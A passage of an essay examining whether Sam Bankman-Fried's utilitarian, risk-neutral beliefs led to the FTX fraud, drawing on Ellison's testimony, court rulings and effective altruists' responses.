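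For most people, each extra dollar is worth less the more they have. Bankman-Fried argued that money for charity is different, because the world's problems are so large that a donor will not run out of good things to fund. In a 2020 Twitter thread, he imagined having $100,000 and being offered a bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times his stake. Under the Kelly rule, he would bet about $10,000. He said he would probably bet more like $50,000, because the value of money to him was closer to proportional than logarithmic.

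The argument is reasonable for a small donor. If thousands of people fund malaria nets, one person's second $1,000 buys about as many nets as the first. The argument was weaker for Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, introduced him in a 2022 podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects. A donor that large tends to fund the best projects first, so the more he gives, the worse the remaining options are. The people and charities that plan around his money also suffer if it suddenly disappears.

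In Cowen's game, however, the stakes are whole worlds. A utilitarian has to say that two equally happy and entirely separate Earths are twice as good as one, so the Kelly rule gives him no reason to refuse the bet unless he gives up part of his theory.

Even someone who accepts proportional value has little room for error with odds of 51%. If the true chance of winning is below 50%, the bet has a negative expected value, so an overestimate of just over one percentage point reverses the answer. A small amount of harm to other people does too. If losing costs the gambler 1 unit and costs other people h units, the expected gain from a round is

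(0.51 × 1) − 0.49 × (1 + h) = 0.02 − 0.49h

This falls to zero when h is about 0.04, so a gambler with $1 billion at stake should refuse the bet if losing would also do others more than about $41 million in harm.

None of this justifies betting with other people's money. A risk-neutral donor may have good reason to stake his whole fortune on a new company, but customers who deposit their savings have not agreed to share that risk. Losing everything would usually hurt them much more than doubling their money would help them, so a utilitarian who gambles with their savings should not value those savings in proportion to the amount. To get from risk neutrality to fraud, Bankman-Fried would also have had to believe that rules against lying and stealing don't bind someone who expects to do more good by breaking them.

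### What Caroline Ellison said

The best evidence that he did believe this comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend. She pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 she testified against him. According to Ellison, he called himself a utilitarian and thought attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism didn't work. She said he thought the only moral rule that mattered was to do whatever would maximise utility.

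If Ellison's account is accurate, Bankman-Fried had considered something like Hare's defence of ordinary rules and rejected it, which made him a naive consequentialist in the full sense. She said his views had made her more willing to lie and steal over time, and that when she joined Alameda she would not have believed she would send lenders a false balance sheet. In 2022 she prepared seven versions of the balance sheet for him, and he chose one that hid how much Alameda had borrowed from FTX.

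She also testified that he had said he would be happy to flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as the world would be more than twice as good if he won. Judge Kaplan recalled this at the sentencing, describing Bankman-Fried as a man willing to bet "the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quoted the judge's remark alongside his own earlier exchange with Bankman-Fried about the 51% game.

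Ellison was hoping for a shorter sentence, which gave her a reason to say that Bankman-Fried had changed her morals. Her testimony about the coin fits what he had told Cowen in public. What she said about lying and stealing has less independent support, probably because he was unlikely to express such views publicly while he wanted customers' deposits.

### Did his beliefs cause the fraud?

People who think his beliefs contributed to FTX's collapse can point to how he ran his companies. Most founders become more cautious as they get rich, because they have more to lose and little use for another billion. Bankman-Fried had convinced himself that this reason for caution didn't apply to him. Ellison testified that in 2021 he asked her what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into investments it couldn't quickly sell. He went ahead even after she told him that if markets fell sharply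 and lenders called in their loans, Alameda would almost certainly need FTX customers' money to repay them.

He had also told students that if they thought a plan to earn money to donate had more than a 30% chance of reaching its target, they were almost certainly not being ambitious enough. Someone who follows this advice will usually fail, which is acceptable if the money is his own and he is prepared to fail. Someone who isn't prepared to fail, and has access to billions of dollars of other people's money, will be strongly tempted to use it.

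On the other reading, he committed an ordinary fraud and his philosophy made it look nobler. In an opinion quoted by Neumeister, the appeals court found that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on property and political donations as well as investments. He lived in a Bahamas penthouse that cost about $30 million. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, testified that the software change that let Alameda's balance go below zero was made in July 2019, a few months after FTX opened. At about the same time, Bankman-Fried said on Twitter that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's.

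Many people have committed similar crimes without a moral theory. In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings, destroyed the bank by making larger and larger bets to recover losses he had hidden. The business professor Eugene Soltes interviewed nearly fifty convicted executives for *Why They Do It* (2016) and found that few had carefully weighed the pros and cons of their crimes. Most had acted on impulse or habit and given little thought to the people they harmed. MacAskill later cited this research in explaining why he doubted that Bankman-Fried had calculated that fraud would do the most good.

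Bankman-Fried's own words don't settle the matter. A few days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in a private exchange, which she then published, whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He said it had, though not all of it. He later said he meant the things companies do to look good, not his charitable aims. In court he never argued that he had taken the money for the greater good, because he denied stealing it.

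By November 2026 Bankman-Fried was again talking about total results. Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity*, reports that he told a 14-year-old podcaster that, apart from the fraud, FTX would have been worth it for the good done by the FTX Future Fund, his main charitable foundation. Dellinger's paraphrase is sarcastic and may not do justice to Bankman-Fried's answer. Bankman-Fried may also have had mixed motives, sincerely wanting to help the world while enjoying fame and power, like the young revolutionary Yudkowsky described.

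On the available evidence, Bankman-Fried's beliefs probably made the losses larger, because they gave him reasons to keep raising the stakes after most people would have stopped. It is less likely that he calculated that stealing was best. If Ellison was telling the truth, his beliefs also left him with no principle against using customers' deposits.

### How effective altruists answered

Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run one of the movement's largest foundations, published an essay called *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that people who maximise one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, but they can't measure it reliably and disagree about what it is. Karnofsky thought the movement had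 mostly avoided disaster because its members were moderate people with a normal mixture of values, who did not take its central idea to extremes.

Karnofsky worried that even an unselfish, unbiased person could do great harm by maximising a quantity that omits something important. This differs from Yudkowsky's worry, and Karnofsky was not writing about FTX. A committed maximiser might reply that he should then include whatever is missing, but he can do so only if he knows what it is, and Karnofsky's point was that he often won't.

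As FTX was collapsing, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote on the movement's forum that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable. He wrote that if someone had asked him years earlier whether fraud was worth it to send billions of dollars to good causes, he would have said no without hesitation. He wanted other effective altruists to condemn such fraud publicly too. MacAskill, who had been an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, wrote that if customers' money had been misused, Bankman-Fried must have thought he was above the movement's rules about honesty. "A clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", he added.

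Many of them also argued that the fraud was wrong by consequentialist standards. It kept customers from their savings for years, left charities without grants they had counted on, and made people suspicious of a movement that depends on donors' trust. This is surely correct as a judgement on what happened, but whether the same argument gives someone a reason not to commit a fraud depends on his chance of being caught.

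Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraud would add $10 billion to a man's donations if nobody found out. If people did find out, his customers would lose $8 billion and he could no longer give the $10 billion he would have given honestly. Counting every dollar equally, the fraud breaks even when the chance of discovery, p, satisfies

(1 − p) × 10 = p × (8 + 10)

which gives about 36%. If he also counts the damage to trust and to his movement, and puts it at $50 billion, the figure falls to about 13%. If he leaves out that damage but believes that a donated dollar does ten times as much good as a dollar in a customer's account, it rises to 48%.

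He therefore has to estimate his chance of getting caught, the value of the causes he loves, and the value of a reputation he hasn't yet lost. People are likely to be biased about all three. Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried regretted making "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

Effective altruists had raised these consequentialist objections before the fraud failed, so the criticism that they discovered them only afterwards is unfair if taken literally. Karnofsky's essay predated the failure, Yudkowsky's was fourteen years old, and in *What We Owe the Future*, published that August, MacAskill warned that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice.

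But few people applied the warnings to Bankman-Fried while he was giving away money. The 80,000 Hours podcast had presented him as a positive example, and the interviewer agreed that altruists should be much more open to radical gambles than people betting for themselves. Six days after the bankruptcy, the organisation added a note to the transcript: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned some of the movement's leaders about his honesty and management from 2018 onward, though not about this fraud.

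More fundamentally, the critics object that if fraud is wrong only because of its expected results, then a fraud with good enough odds would be right, and Bankman-Fried's mistake was to get the odds wrong. A two-level consequentialist can reply that people shouldn't trust themselves to identify such a case, but must still admit that one is possible. MacAskill suggested in his book that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. Someone who accepts that can condemn the fraud without asking how likely it was to succeed.

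### Would a firm rule have stopped him?

A rule against using customers' deposits is about as clear as moral rules get. Bankman-Fried could have followed it by keeping the money in accounts that Alameda could not touch. The law already applies such a rule. He argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually get their money back. The judges answered that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

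Bankman-Fried's investments turned out better than expected in 2022. EconoTimes reports that by July 2026, FTX's estate had scheduled payments that would bring customers with approved claims to 105% of what they were owed. But the estate valued those claims at November 2022 prices, and some customers complained that they had missed the large gains since then. Customers also went without their money for years. A consequentialist who judges acts by their actual results has to give some credit for the repayments, but would have to give none if the same investments had failed. Under the rule against touching deposits, using the money was wrong however the investments turned out.

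So the case fairly easily satisfies one of the three conditions for blaming a decision procedure, since a simple rule would have prevented the fraud if Bankman-Fried had kept to it. But he was unlikely to adopt one as an ethical injunction because, by Ellison's account, he had already decided that such rules had no good justification. He might also have found a way round the wording. He still describes what happened as a problem that margin businesses have, and someone who thinks he is borrowing money can sincerely believe that he has never stolen anything.

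The rule could also have worked through other people. Wang wrote the code that gave Alameda its privileges, and Ellison prepared the false balance sheets. If either had refused and told the customers, the fraud would have been much harder to continue. Ellison said she had found such things unthinkable when she started, so she apparently accepted the rule at first and gradually abandoned it while working for someone who told her it didn't matter. FTX also had no board or finance department strong enough to refuse Bankman-Fried. Ordinary companies don't rely on their founder's conscience to protect deposits, and auditors can check whether the money is there without knowing the founder's moral views.
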